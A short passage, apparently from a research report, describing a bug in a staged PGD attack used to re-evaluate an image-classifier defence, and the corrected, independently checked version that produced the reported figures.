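Fort found an error in the first version of this re-evaluation. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured the bound in each stage from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel could have moved by 80 levels instead of 8. Zhang and colleagues, who had discussed the defence with Fort, corrected the code. Their revised PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence. The figures in the table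 come from the corrected version.
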